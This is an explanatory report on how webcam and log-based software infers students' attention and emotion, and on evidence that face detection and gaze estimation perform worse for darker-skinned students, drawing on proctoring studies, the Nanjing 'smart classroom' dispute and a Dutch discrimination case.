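# Bias in software that senses students' attention and emotion

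## How software reads a student's attention and emotion

Learner-state predictors are programs that infer whether a student is attentive, bored, confused or frustrated. They use sensor data, such as webcam video, or a log of what the student clicked and typed. Universities use them in lecture halls, and researchers build them into tutoring programs so the programs can respond when a student gets stuck. Researchers call emotional states "affect", which in studies of learning mainly means boredom, confusion, frustration and engaged concentration. Related research tries to detect mind wandering, when attention drifts from the task to unrelated thoughts.

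*Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026), a review of some fifty studies, puts mind wandering at roughly 30% of study time and links it to poorer learning across subjects and ages. No behavioural or brain signal identifies it with certainty, so researchers still check their detectors against students' own reports. Cameras and logs supply only indirect evidence, such as the angle of a head, a lowered eyebrow or a long pause before an answer.

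### From a webcam image to an action

Take one student watching a recorded lecture at home with her webcam on. A typical program handles her image in this order:

1. **Face detection.** The program searches the frame for a face and draws a box around it. This is different from recognising whose face it is. If it finds no face, the later steps have nothing to work on.
2. **Landmarks.** Inside the box it places points on the corners of the eyes, the brows, the nose, the lips and the jaw.
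3. **Head pose and gaze.** From the layout of those points it calculates how far her head is turned, raised and tilted. From the eye region it performs gaze estimation, computing the direction or the screen point at which she is looking.
4. **Facial movements.** It scores "action units", a standard list of muscle movements such as lowering the brow or raising the corners of the lips.
5. **Classification.** A classifier turns these numbers into a judgement about her state. Its developers trained it on labels: human judgements or self-reports attached to earlier recordings.
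6. **Score and threshold.** The classifier outputs, say, 0.64 for mind wandering. If someone has set the threshold at 0.6, she counts as wandering; at 0.7 she does not.
7. **Action.** The tutoring program replays the last passage, or a teacher sees a warning and speaks to her, or nothing happens.

Up to the fourth step, the software deals with just geometry and muscles. Only the labels describe attention and emotion, and the people who supply those labels have their own biases.

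Many studies use OpenFace, a free toolkit, for the first four steps. *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (2026) points out that work built on it depends heavily on a frontal view, steady lighting and a sharp image of the face. None of these conditions is met when a student has a lamp behind her and a laptop off to one side.

Newer systems skip some of the middle steps. *ViBED-Net* (Gothwal, Banaerjee and Biswas, 2025) feeds a crop of the face and the whole video frame into image networks, which learn their own features and use them to assign an engagement class. Anyone checking the result therefore has fewer intermediate values to inspect. For example, there is no head angle to compare with a measured one.

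Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, give a nearly complete working example. They used a dataset of 57 students recorded by cameras and smartwatches in ordinary classes. They discarded frames in which the face was not visible, kept the first usable frame of each second, and gave the model ten seconds at a time. The model estimated attention in the last second on a scale from 1 to 5, and they compared this estimate with the average rating from experts. The whole calculation took about 51 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, fast enough to update the estimate every second.

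### Which products use which parts

**Classroom cameras** capture many small, partly hidden faces, so the software relies heavily on heads and bodies. *Context Matters* (2026) describes EduSense, a research system that extracts raised hands, crossed arms, smiles and head direction from body joints and facial landmarks. The method in *Gaze to Insight* (2026) finds each head, estimates where that student is looking, and checks whether that point is inside a box around a classmate's head or an object on the table. Some products report only totals for the room, but a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a middle school where the system sent students' attentiveness scores to the teacher in real time (*Facial-recognition technology used to monitor student engagement in Chinese school*).

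Tutoring systems may use a webcam, a dedicated eye tracker, or neither. Webcams are cheap and widely available, but they typically detect mind wandering less accurately than more expensive sensors, as Bodonhelyi and colleagues note.

**Exam proctoring software** uses the same face detection, head pose estimation and gaze estimation to look for cheating. It treats a long look to the side as a possible sign of cheating, where a tutoring program might treat it as distraction. Studies of these products supply much of the evidence on what happens when software fails to detect a face.

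**Log-based detectors** need no camera. They use data such as the time between actions, requests for hints and runs of wrong answers, so skin tone and lighting cannot affect their input. They still involve a classifier, labels, a threshold and an action, and their results can still differ between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a review by Baker and Hawn, cites emotion detectors that worked worse for urban, rural and suburban students alike when developers trained one detector on all three groups than when they trained a separate one for each.

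### The dispute at Nanjing University

In the autumn of 2026 Nanjing University, a public university in eastern China, told students that it would use its newly upgraded "smart classroom" system to record attendance in certain courses for a week. A screenshot that then spread online showed camera images above counts of late students, an attendance rate and a "heads-up rate", the share of students with their heads raised. According to the news report *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (王, 2026), one teacher had also warned a class that the attendance data would directly affect coursework marks and might lead to students losing their exam result.

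According to the same report, the contract is worth more than 31.5 million yuan and covers 113 classrooms on one campus. The Star's *Debate erupts over China university’s US$4.6m smart system tracking ‘head-raising rates’* (2026) gives the value as US$4.6 million. The tender called for face detection, face recognition, automatic head counts and calculation of the heads-up rate. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), a digest of Chinese online debate, adds that the system can reportedly track whether instructors stand, sit or walk about, and flag "sensitive words" in discussion.

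The university responded on 4 November. 王 reports that it denied any link between attendance data and marks, and said the system does not collect facial data or recognise faces without authorisation. It also said that it no longer calculates the heads-up rate, because students now learn in more varied ways in class, and that the screenshot came from online teaching supervision at its Suzhou campus in May. 全国教育辟谣平台's *智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026), a commentary from a national platform for rebutting rumours about education, cautioned against treating the technical options listed in a tender as functions in use. That caution is fair, and it leaves some doubt about which functions ever ran, and where.

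Critics objected mainly that students had not been asked for consent, as students themselves told reporters, and that posture is a poor guide to attention. The blogger Ye Kefei, whom China Digital Times translated, argued that the algorithm cannot distinguish a student bent over a textbook from one whose head is up but whose mind is elsewhere. 刘 (2026), writing as a teacher in *大学课堂“抬头率”能说明什么？*, argued that a single percentage across classroom tasks is hard to interpret because listening to an explanation, annotating a text, working out a problem and talking to classmates each call for a different posture.

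中国新闻周刊's *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026) reports similar tools at Jiangnan University and elsewhere, and describes inspections based on attendance, front-row seating and heads-up rates (the share of students looking up). One lecturer told the magazine that his university's system cannot distinguish taking notes on a laptop from doing something else on it. He guessed that his own heads-up rate was about 10%, and recalled that the best-liked teachers from his student days had rates no higher. The columnist 何 (2026), in *壹快评｜大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, is more sympathetic to measuring a class as a whole, but not to grading individuals by it. He quotes one university's claim that attention rose 14% after installation, with no account of how attention was measured.

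The Nanjing case is about consent and interpretation. The press accounts don't compare groups of students, so they provide no evidence on whether such a system works less well for some students.

### Measuring how often the software is wrong

Suppose 100 students are watching an online lecture and 30 of them are mind wandering. The software flags 21 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70, for a total of 35. The first three measures and kappa below use these numbers.

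| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common a state is in a group | 30 of 100 students are wandering: 30% |
| Hit rate | Share of students truly in a state whom the software identifies as being in it | 21 of 30: 70% |
| False alarm rate | Share of students not in a state whom the software wrongly places in it | 14 of 70: 20% |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Wandering students score 0.9 and 0.4, attentive ones 0.6 and 0.2; the wandering student scores higher in 3 of 4 pairs: 0.75 |
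| Kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce; 0 is chance, 1 is perfect | Software and labels agree on 77 students, chance would give 56: (77 − 56) / (100 − 56) = 0.48 |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between the predicted and the labelled score | Experts give 4, 3 and 2, the software 3.7, 3.2 and 2.4: average error 0.3 |

Lowering the threshold flags more students, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate each rise or stay the same. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models but less informative about what will happen in a particular classroom.

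The base rate strongly affects how often the software's flags are wrong. In the example, 14 of the 35 flagged students, or 40%, were paying attention. If only 10 of the 100 students were wandering and the hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, the software would flag 7 students correctly and 18 wrongly, so 72% of its flags would be mistakes.

Plain accuracy can also mislead. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 70 of the original 100 students, but its kappa would be zero. Mean absolute error has the same weakness. If experts rate nine moments at 4 and one at 2, a program that always outputs 4 has an average error of 0.2 but misses the single lapse. The best model that Fragkiadakis and colleagues tested had a mean absolute error of 0.283 points on the five-point scale. Whether that is good depends on how much the experts' ratings varied.

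Except for a base rate known independently, all of these figures also depend on the labels being correct. If the raters misjudged a student, software that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

### Three faults that share the name "bias"

Baker and Hawn observe that writers on education use "bias" in several overlapping senses, from statistical error to social discrimination. In their review, they use it more narrowly to mean that a model performs substantially better or worse for some groups than for others. It helps to separate three faults in software that senses students, since each needs a different test and a different fix.

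**Sometimes the software produces no reading at all** because it fails to find the face or loses the eyes behind a reflection. Accuracy figures often leave these failures out. Fragkiadakis and colleagues removed frames without a visible face, so their error of 0.283 describes only moments when the face was visible. Coverage, the share of moments for which the system produces any reading of a student, shows how much is missing. Results also depend on how a developer handles the missing readings. In a hypothetical lecture, 88 of 95 students have their heads up and the camera misses five of those 88. If the developer leaves the five out, the heads-up rate is 83 of 90, or 92%. If the developer counts them as heads-down, the rate falls to 83 of 95, or 87%, and five attentive students are misclassified.

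The software can find a student's face but measure her gaze or expression inaccurately. It might place her gaze on the window while she is reading the edge of her screen, or register a frown when she isn't frowning. Researchers can test for this directly, for example by asking people to look at a dot in a known position and measuring how far off the estimate is.

**An accurate measurement with the wrong meaning.** Software can correctly measure the angle of a student's lowered head and still misread her as inattentive when she is taking notes. A better camera would not fix this. This was the complaint about the heads-up rate at Nanjing, and 刘 notes that a number can be very precise without having an equally precise relation to the purpose of education. People can also introduce the mistake later by putting a sound reading to a new use. Baker and Hawn give the example of a detector designed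 to identify disengaged students for formative purposes, which someone then uses to assign participation grades.

These faults disadvantage a group when they affect its members more than other students and someone, or some program, acts on the readings. If a program misses one face in ten whoever the student is, it serves everyone poorly. If it misses one in fifty among most students but one in five among students with darker skin, the fault is uneven, though the errors themselves harm nobody until the readings are used. A tutoring program that offers help only to students it reads as confused will pass over those it cannot read, and a lecturer who deducts marks for inattention will penalize the students with the most false alarms.

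## When the camera does not find the face

Face detection, the first step in any camera-based software that senses students' attention or emotion, fails more often for people with darker skin. Most evidence from real students comes from exam proctoring, which universities introduced for many students at once during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tutoring software often runs with different cameras and settings, so the proctoring figures show what can go wrong but not how often a particular tutoring program misses a face.

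### How a detector finds a face

One long-established method, the Haar cascade, uses only brightness. The program converts the frame to shades of grey and slides a small square window across it, then repeats this with larger windows to find faces nearer the camera. In each window it adds up the brightness of neighbouring rectangles and subtracts one total from another. A band across the eyes, for example, is usually darker than the band below it, across the cheeks. The program compares each difference with a threshold derived from training pictures, some with faces and some without. A window has to pass a long series of these tests, and the program discards it at the first failure. Where enough overlapping windows pass every test, the program reports a face.

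Newer detectors use neural networks, which learn their own visual patterns and give each candidate box a confidence score. The software treats any box that scores below the developer's threshold as containing no face.

Both methods rely on differences in brightness, which shrink on dark skin in poor light. On a hypothetical webcam that records brightness from 0 to 255, a light-skinned student's cheeks might register at 180 and the band across her eyes at 120, a difference of 60. For a dark-skinned student in the same room, the values might be 70 and 45, a difference of 25. If each student sits in front of a bright window, the camera darkens everything because it sets its exposure for the whole frame. Halving every value would reduce the differences to 30 and 12.5. Detectors commonly rescale the contrast inside each patch of the image before testing it, which removes part of the problem. But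 rescaling also magnifies the camera's noise, and it cannot restore detail that the camera recorded as plain black.

The training pictures matter too. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) adds labels for ethnicity and sex to WIDER-FACE, a standard collection for training and testing face detectors. The largest of its four ethnic categories makes up about 71% of the labelled images, and none of the others exceeds 12%. A detector can do well on such a collection overall while doing badly on the smaller groups. Balancing the pictures may not be enough, because classifiers tend to do worse on dark-skinned people whichever balancing method developers use, according to the research summarised in *WIDER-FAIR*. In the earlier face-detection studies it cites, detectors consistently did worse on dark-skinned people, but the results conflicted on whether they did worse on men or women.

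*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on photographs with realistic kinds of noise added. The services generally made more errors on people who were older, masculine-presenting or darker-skinned, and on dimly lit photographs.

One result from a neighbouring field suggests that poor light, which is cheap to fix, does not explain the whole gap. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a test of software that detects whole people. The software did about equally well on darker and lighter skin in dim light, but did better on lighter skin in good light. However, the collection had relatively few pictures of people with darker skin, and when the researchers compared equal numbers, they found no significant gap on one of their two measures. Whole-body detection can also use clothing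 and outline, so the pattern may not hold for faces on a webcam.

### From a missed face to a refused login, a flag or a gap

What a missed face costs the student depends on how the developer programmed the product to treat an empty result.

Some products keep a student out of an exam if the camera does not find her face. Proctorio, an American proctoring company, requires students to pass a webcam check before they can see the exam questions. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), a translated press release from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes one student's complaint that the software also shut her out during exams, forcing her to log in again.

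Other products let the exam continue and write a report for the instructor. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) explains that proctoring software can flag any moment when it detects no face or more than one, and that a person still needs to review these flags to avoid penalising students unfairly. That review often doesn't happen. The digital-rights group EFF cites research by the proctoring company ProctorU in which only about 10% of faculty members reviewed the video of flagged students, and a University of Iowa audit that found a similar figure of 14%.

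When the camera does not find a student's face, a learner-state predictor usually has a gap in its data, as with the frames that Fragkiadakis and colleagues discarded, and the student gets no help during those minutes. If the developer instead treats a missing face as a sign that the student has left or turned away, the software records her as inattentive.

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) cites reports of Black and Afro-Latina students shining bright lights on their faces so that proctoring software would detect them. The lights were uncomfortable and disrupted the exam.

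### The Louisville study

The most detailed field evidence comes from the University of Louisville in Kentucky. For *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) collected the reports that Respondus Monitor gave to instructors in autumn 2020. The reports covered one exam in each of four large science and technology courses, with about 357 students in all.

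Respondus Monitor records the share of the exam during which it detected a face. It also flags events such as "missing from frame" and combines the flags into a priority score of low, medium or high, so the instructor knows whose video to review first. Data on each student's sex came from university records, and students had reported their own race.

To classify skin tone, a researcher compared the photograph that each student took at the start of the exam with an expanded version of the Fitzpatrick scale, a chart of six skin types. A second researcher did the same for 40 of the photographs. The two chose the same category only 47% of the time, but were within one category 97.5% of the time. The team therefore merged the six categories into three.

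| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

At those detection rates, the software would fail to detect the face of an average student with darker skin for about 13 minutes of a one-hour exam, compared with about 5 minutes for a student with lighter skin. "Missing from frame" flags account for roughly four-fifths of the difference in total flags between these two groups, which suggests that face detection is the main source of the difference. Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to receive a medium or high priority score, although 82% of all students received a low one.

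The software flagged only part of the time when it could not find a face, which reduces the effect of these failures on proctoring. Software that predicts a learner's state is affected for all of that time, because it has no reading without a face.

#### Women with the darkest skin

Overall, men and women received similar numbers of flags, and the software detected men's faces slightly less often. When Yoder-Himes and colleagues looked at sex and skin tone together, they found that women with darker skin were 4.36 times as likely to be flagged as women with medium skin tones and 5.6 times as likely as women with lighter skin.

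The paper also concludes that these women were far more likely to be flagged than men with darker skin, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for a gap between women with darker and lighter skin. The study had only 24 women and 17 men with darker skin, and the software detected the women's faces for 78% of the exam and the men's for 81%, a small difference. Most of the men's results were not statistically significant, as one would expect with a group of 17 even if the software worked badly for them.

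#### Other explanations for the gap

The team checked whether the students with more flags had cheated more, or had worse rooms or internet connections, by watching the 298 videos that were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12 videos, none of them of Black students, and the software had given 8 of the 12 a low priority score. Students of all groups leaned on their hands, slouched and left the frame at similar rates. Internet interruptions were slightly more common among students with darker skin, but flags for them were rare in every group.

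Lighting is harder to rule out as a cause. Students with darker and medium skin were somewhat more likely to have their light behind them or to one side (p = 0.032). The researchers doubted that such a slight difference could explain such large gaps, and they found no link between the position of the light and flags across all students. But light from behind could barely affect flags for most students while greatly increasing them for those with dark skin, and a test on all students together would largely miss that.

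*TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) shows that a widely used formula for computing skin tone from an image is sensitive to lighting. Lighting may also affect how human coders judge skin tone. A student in a dim room looks darker in her photograph and is also harder to detect, so dim rooms alone could produce some of the pattern in the table. The results by self-reported race are useful here because they do not depend on anyone's reading of a photograph. The software detected Black students' faces for significantly less of the exam than White students' faces, and the position of the light did not differ significantly by race.

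The averages may also hide a lot of variation. Among the 12 students with possible cheating behaviour, the median number of flags was 2 and the highest was 57, so a few extreme cases could pull up the average of a group of 41. The study covers one product at one university in one term, and does not include data on what instructors did with the reports. University records showed only three cases in which staff used the software's output to support a formal accusation, though instructors told the researchers that informal use was common.

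### Tests of the models inside two products

Field data such as Louisville's combine the effects of the detector, the room, the camera and the student's behaviour. Other researchers have taken the models out of proctoring products and run them on collections of photographs, which removes most of the other effects but does not show how the models perform during an exam.

#### Proctorio and OpenCV

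In 2021 Satheesan, a student and software researcher, examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that the face detection files had the same names as models from OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and performed identically to them on the same set of faces. A security researcher consulted by Motherboard reproduced the analysis.

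Satheesan then ran the OpenCV models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection labelled by race. The models failed to detect a face in 57% of the images labelled Black, 41% of those labelled Middle Eastern, 40% of White, 37% of East Asian, 35% of Southeast Asian or Indian, and 33% of Latino. Skin tone alone would not produce that order. The rate for Black faces is the outlier, and the other rates are fairly close together.

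Proctorio disputed both the files and the photographs that outside researchers had used. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a blog post about OpenCV that it updated in October 2023, the company confirmed that it uses the library's Haar features and edge detection. It said it ships OpenCV's default models alongside its own, which it trains on webcam images divided equally by perceived gender, skin tone and age. It conceded that the default models "might have bias", but maintained that the researchers had tested outdated files or decoys. In a companion post about FairFace, Proctorio objected that the collection includes children, cartoons, side views and people hiding their faces, but no webcam images. The post also quotes Satheesan and a co-author as calling their own work "a flawed blog post".

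The objection to the photographs is reasonable when applied to the absolute figures. A product that missed 40% of White students in an ordinary exam would have been unusable, so 57% can't be taken as the failure rate for Black students in exams. The objection is less convincing as an explanation for the gap, because the awkward pictures would have to be much more common among the faces labelled Black, and Proctorio offers no evidence that they are. Proctorio also doesn't explain in its reply when the product uses the default models and when it uses its own.

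#### Examplify's identity check

*Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) examined ExamSoft's Examplify, then the most common exam software in American law schools. The team tested face matching, which comes after face detection. Examplify compares the student's face with a stored photograph before the exam, and can repeat the comparison during it, to confirm the student's identity. The team identified the model as the publicly available face-api.js and measured how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person.

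| Failure to match the same person | Black | White | Asian | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II (government photographs) | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | Hispanic 0.1% |
| LFWA+ (uncontrolled conditions) | 23% | 22% | 18% | Indian 21% |
| VGGFace2 (images from web searches) | 20% | 13% | 14% | Indian 11% |

Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that the collections are labelled only by race, though people sometimes cite the study as a test of skin tone. The disadvantage for Black people was clear in one collection, a single percentage point in another, and reversed in the government photographs, where errors were rare for everyone. The conditions in which a picture was taken mattered far more than race. The model also became much less reliable as the lighting differed more from that in the reference photograph, which can easily happen when a student starts an exam in daylight and finishes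 after dark.

The researchers recommended that people, not software, verify identities. ExamSoft already offered something close to that. *Remote proctoring vendors to senators trust us*, Biometric Update's summary of the industry's answers to US senators, notes that staff can confirm a student's identity manually later, though this helps only if the software has let the student start.

### The case against Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam

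Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, took her exams at home using Proctorio in the 2020–21 academic year. She repeatedly received the messages "face not found" and "room too dark", and sat with a lamp shining in her face so the software would detect her. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions on discrimination are not binding. The institute also cannot impose fines or award damages (*Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, Erasmus Magazine, 2022).

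In its interim decision of 9 December 2022, the Institute found that Pocornie had presented enough facts to support a presumption of discrimination by the software, but it did not find that discrimination had taken place. According to the press release that PONT Data&Privacy carried, the Institute relied on both sides' agreement that she had been inconvenienced several times, and on academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on dark skin. She had no effective way of inspecting the software herself, and the Court of Justice of the European Union allows people in that position to rely on more general data.

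The university had cited an investigation that an outside firm carried out for Proctorio, but the investigation was not public. The university's own login data did not allow an adequate comparison between Pocornie and other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated. The press release contains no finding about how the university handled her complaint.

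**The final decision, 17 October 2023.** The Institute ruled in the university's favour on the software. According to the ruling, quoted in Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023), the university had shown that Pocornie had no more problems than other students, and that her skin colour had not caused the ones she had. A slow verification and a restart were due to other things, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses". The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. Erasmus Magazine reports that the Institute also did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on the company's information.

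The Institute ruled against the university over its handling of the complaint, which had taken seven months. *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* (Ad Valvas) and *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (Erasmus Magazine, 2023) describe this as a finding of discrimination. In its own, milder statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university acknowledges that it did not handle the complaint "with sufficient care" and apologises.

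Proctorio had given its version two weeks earlier in *Response to RTL Nieuws*. It said Pocornie entered 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and the other after a two-minute delay, and that in a support chat she had herself identified her glasses as the cause. The chat is direct evidence about that delay, but the entry times are weaker evidence about the other exams. Pocornie's point was that her white fellow students did not need a lamp, and the log does not show whether a student used one. A student who has learned to set one up before the exam may pass the check as quickly as everyone else.

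Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group that criticised the university's statistical report at the request of Pocornie's supporters, complains in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that the Institute looked at her case in isolation and did not examine whether the software discriminates in general. Deciding whether software discriminated against one student takes different evidence from deciding whether it discriminates in general. A gap like the one at Louisville makes it more likely that software will miss a dark-skinned student, but it rarely shows why the software missed a particular student on a given day. One student's satisfactory login record is also a poor test of whether a product with millions of users discriminates.

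### Retests since 2025

All these tests concern software from 2023 or earlier, and vendors have had time to replace their models. Proctorio says it has improved its own several times. Two of its executives, Olsen and DeWees, write in *Paving the Way for Ethical Technology* that a 2021 audit found "no measurable bias" in its face detection. *Dave Ernest on AI Proctoring and Equity* (2025), also written for the company, cites independent audits that verify fairness in face detection but gives no figures.

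Proctorio's *Privacy and Security* page lists a June 2025 certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certification does not measure how often the detector finds faces of each skin tone, and the page does not give those figures. The company offers its audit reports to current and prospective customers, so a university may be able to see more than the public can.

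There appears to be no public independent retest of Respondus Monitor, Proctorio or Examplify from 2025 or 2026 that reports error rates by skin tone. The Louisville gap may have closed since 2020, but the published evidence is too old to show whether it has.

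## Errors in estimating where a student looks

Once software has found a student's face, it can estimate where she is looking, but never exactly. Mind-wandering detectors that use these estimates inherit their errors. There is less evidence on group differences in gaze estimation than in face detection. The first large comparison of gaze models by ethnicity and gender appeared only in April 2026, and the main accuracy figures for commercial webcam trackers come from the companies that sell them.

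### Two ways to estimate gaze

Dedicated eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye, which is invisible to people but not to the tracker's camera. According to *RELAY* (2025), a study of one such device, the camera detects the pupil by its contrast with the surrounding iris, along with a bright spot where the light reflects off the cornea, the clear front of the eye. In "dark-pupil" mode, the light comes from one side of the camera, so very little of it reflects from inside the eye back to the camera and the pupil looks black.

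When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the image while the bright spot hardly moves. When the head shifts slightly, both move together. The tracker therefore bases its estimate on the distance and direction from the spot to the centre of the pupil, which change mainly when the eye turns.

An ordinary webcam has no infrared lamp and records too few pixels of the eye to measure such a reflection. Most webcam software instead uses an appearance-based model, a neural network that estimates gaze direction as two angles, one horizontal and one vertical, from a picture of the face or eyes. Developers train the network on pictures of people looking in known directions. It can learn to use anything in those pictures that correlates with gaze, such as the position of the iris between the lids, the turn of the head or a shadow under the brow. The model may be less accurate for a student if few of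 the pictures show eyes like hers.

### Measuring the error, and what calibration does

Researchers express the error as an angle. Let t be an arrow from the eye to the point where the person is really looking, and g an arrow from the eye in the direction that the software estimates. Then:

error = arccos( (g · t) / (|g| × |t|) )

Here g · t is the dot product (multiply the matching coordinates and add the results), and |g| and |t| are the lengths of the arrows. Suppose a student sits 60 cm from her screen and looks at a point straight ahead, but the software places her gaze 5 cm to the right. In centimetres, t is (0, 0, 60) and g is (5, 0, 60). The dot product is 3,600 and the lengths are 60 and 60.21, so the error is the angle whose cosine is 3,600 / (60 × 60.21), or about 4.8 degrees. At that distance, an error of one degree moves the estimated point roughly one centimetre on the screen.

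In *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error in gaze readings and treat missing readings as a separate problem. Inaccuracy is a steady offset from the true point, and imprecision is scatter in the readings while the eye is still. Averaging the readings over a second reduces the scatter but not the offset.

Calibration removes much of the offset. The student looks at a series of dots in known positions, often five to thirteen. The software then adjusts the formula that turns its measurements into screen points until its estimates fall close to the dots. Each student needs a separate calibration because corneas differ in shape, and because the part of the retina with the sharpest vision does not lie exactly behind the centre of the pupil.

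Calibration assumes that the student is looking at each dot. A distracted student may not be, and one with nystagmus or strabismus may be unable to hold both eyes on it. A good calibration can also become inaccurate later. Niehorster and colleagues explain that head movements and changes in pupil size can both shift the estimate when the person's gaze has not moved. During a lecture, a change from a dark video to a white slide shrinks a student's pupils and so can introduce an error.

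### Glasses, eyelids, lashes and eye colour

Glasses can interfere with both infrared and webcam eye tracking. The lenses reflect infrared light, and these reflections can cover the cornea's reflection or be mistaken for it. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* (2023), a review, reports that glasses make infrared readings less precise, while contact lenses make them less accurate. In a webcam image, the frame can hide part of the eye and the lenses can reflect the screen. In *WebET 3.0* (2023), a validation study by iMotions, which sells webcam eye tracking, wearing glasses was the only personal characteristic with a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

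According to the same review, narrow eyes reduce the accuracy and precision of infrared tracking, and lashes that point downwards reduce its accuracy. A lid or lash can cover part of the pupil or the bright spot. If the tracker detects only the lower half of a pupil, for example, it may place the centre too low and estimate the wrong gaze direction.

Webcams have a related problem because they usually sit above the screen. When a student reads something near the bottom, her eyelids come down over her irises. iMotions detected steady gaze on targets in the lower corners for fewer people than on targets in the centre, and suggested lowered eyelids as a possible reason. Subtitles and answer buttons are often near the bottom of the screen. The problem is presumably worse for students whose eyelids already cover more of the eye, though iMotions did not test that.

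Careful set-up can make such differences very small. *Cross-cultural asymmetries in oculomotor interference elicited by gaze distractors* (2021) used a high-end infrared tracker with a chinrest, and the same researcher supervised sessions in China and Italy. The average error after calibration was 0.44 degrees for the Chinese participants and 0.40 degrees for the Italians. These averages exclude failed attempts, because the team accepted a calibration only if its average error was below 1 degree and its worst point was off by less than 1.5 degrees. The set-up also differs from home use, where few students have a chinrest or a supervisor.

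The evidence on eye colour conflicts. The review reports less precise infrared readings for blue eyes than for brown ones. But in *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* (2019), an experiment with 37 South Asian participants, several had irises so dark that the tracker had difficulty distinguishing them from the pupil and sometimes lost the pupil. The researchers excluded seven people using a limit that combined lost tracking with looking away from the target, so the exclusions cannot all be attributed to eye colour. The wavelength of the light and the tracker's settings may explain the disagreement, because both affect the contrast between iris and pupil. A webcam model can also use the edge between the iris and the white of the eye, which is easy to see when the iris is dark. iMotions found no significant effect of eye colour on its webcam tracker (p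 = 0.09).

Sometimes the tracker cannot follow a person's eyes at all. *An Open-source Static Threshold Perimetry Test Using Remote Eye-tracking (Eyecatcher)* (2020) describes a visual field test whose eye tracker could not reliably track 9 of 113 people. Two of the nine wore very strong glasses, and none of the other 104 did. Five of the nine were of African descent, whereas the vast majority of the others were Caucasian or East Asian. The researchers did not know the cause, and nine failures are too few to separate the effect of ethnicity from those of glasses, lighting and chance.

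### Five webcam models compared by ethnicity and gender

*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026) tested five published models on two large collections of images. Gaze360 shows people indoors and outdoors with their heads at many angles, and GazeCapture shows people looking at phones and tablets. The researchers trained all five models on Gaze360 alone, so GazeCapture tested how well the models worked on unfamiliar images.

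Neither collection came with ethnicity or gender labels. A classifier called FairFace assigned initial labels from each person's face, and a human annotator corrected obvious mistakes. Where the annotator could not tell whether the classifier was right about ethnicity, the label became "Unsure" and the team left those frames out of the analysis. The labels therefore record apparent ethnicity and gender, as judged by a program and one annotator who could see its output, rather than how people describe themselves. They also do not measure skin tone.

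| Frames | Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American | Unsure | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze360 | 118,650 | 64,041 | 12,950 | 1,947 | 103,805 | 93,783 |
| GazeCapture | 1,827,875 | 241,127 | 178,250 | 198,252 | 1,244,510 | 1,200,994 |

Only about 7% of the frames in each collection show people labelled Afro-American. On Gaze360, all five models were least accurate for this group:

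| Mean error in degrees | Gaze360: Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American | GazeCapture: Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 40.8 | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 20.0 |

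On Gaze360, errors were 9% to 15% larger for Afro-American faces than for Caucasian faces. On GazeCapture, the gap ranged from 0.4 degrees for GazeTR to 4.4 degrees for CrossGaze. MCGaze had smaller errors for Afro-American faces there, but this means little because errors of about 40 degrees make the model unusable for any group. The results for Asian faces were less consistent. All five models did worse on them than on Caucasian faces in Gaze360, but GazeTR did almost 3 degrees better on them in GazeCapture.

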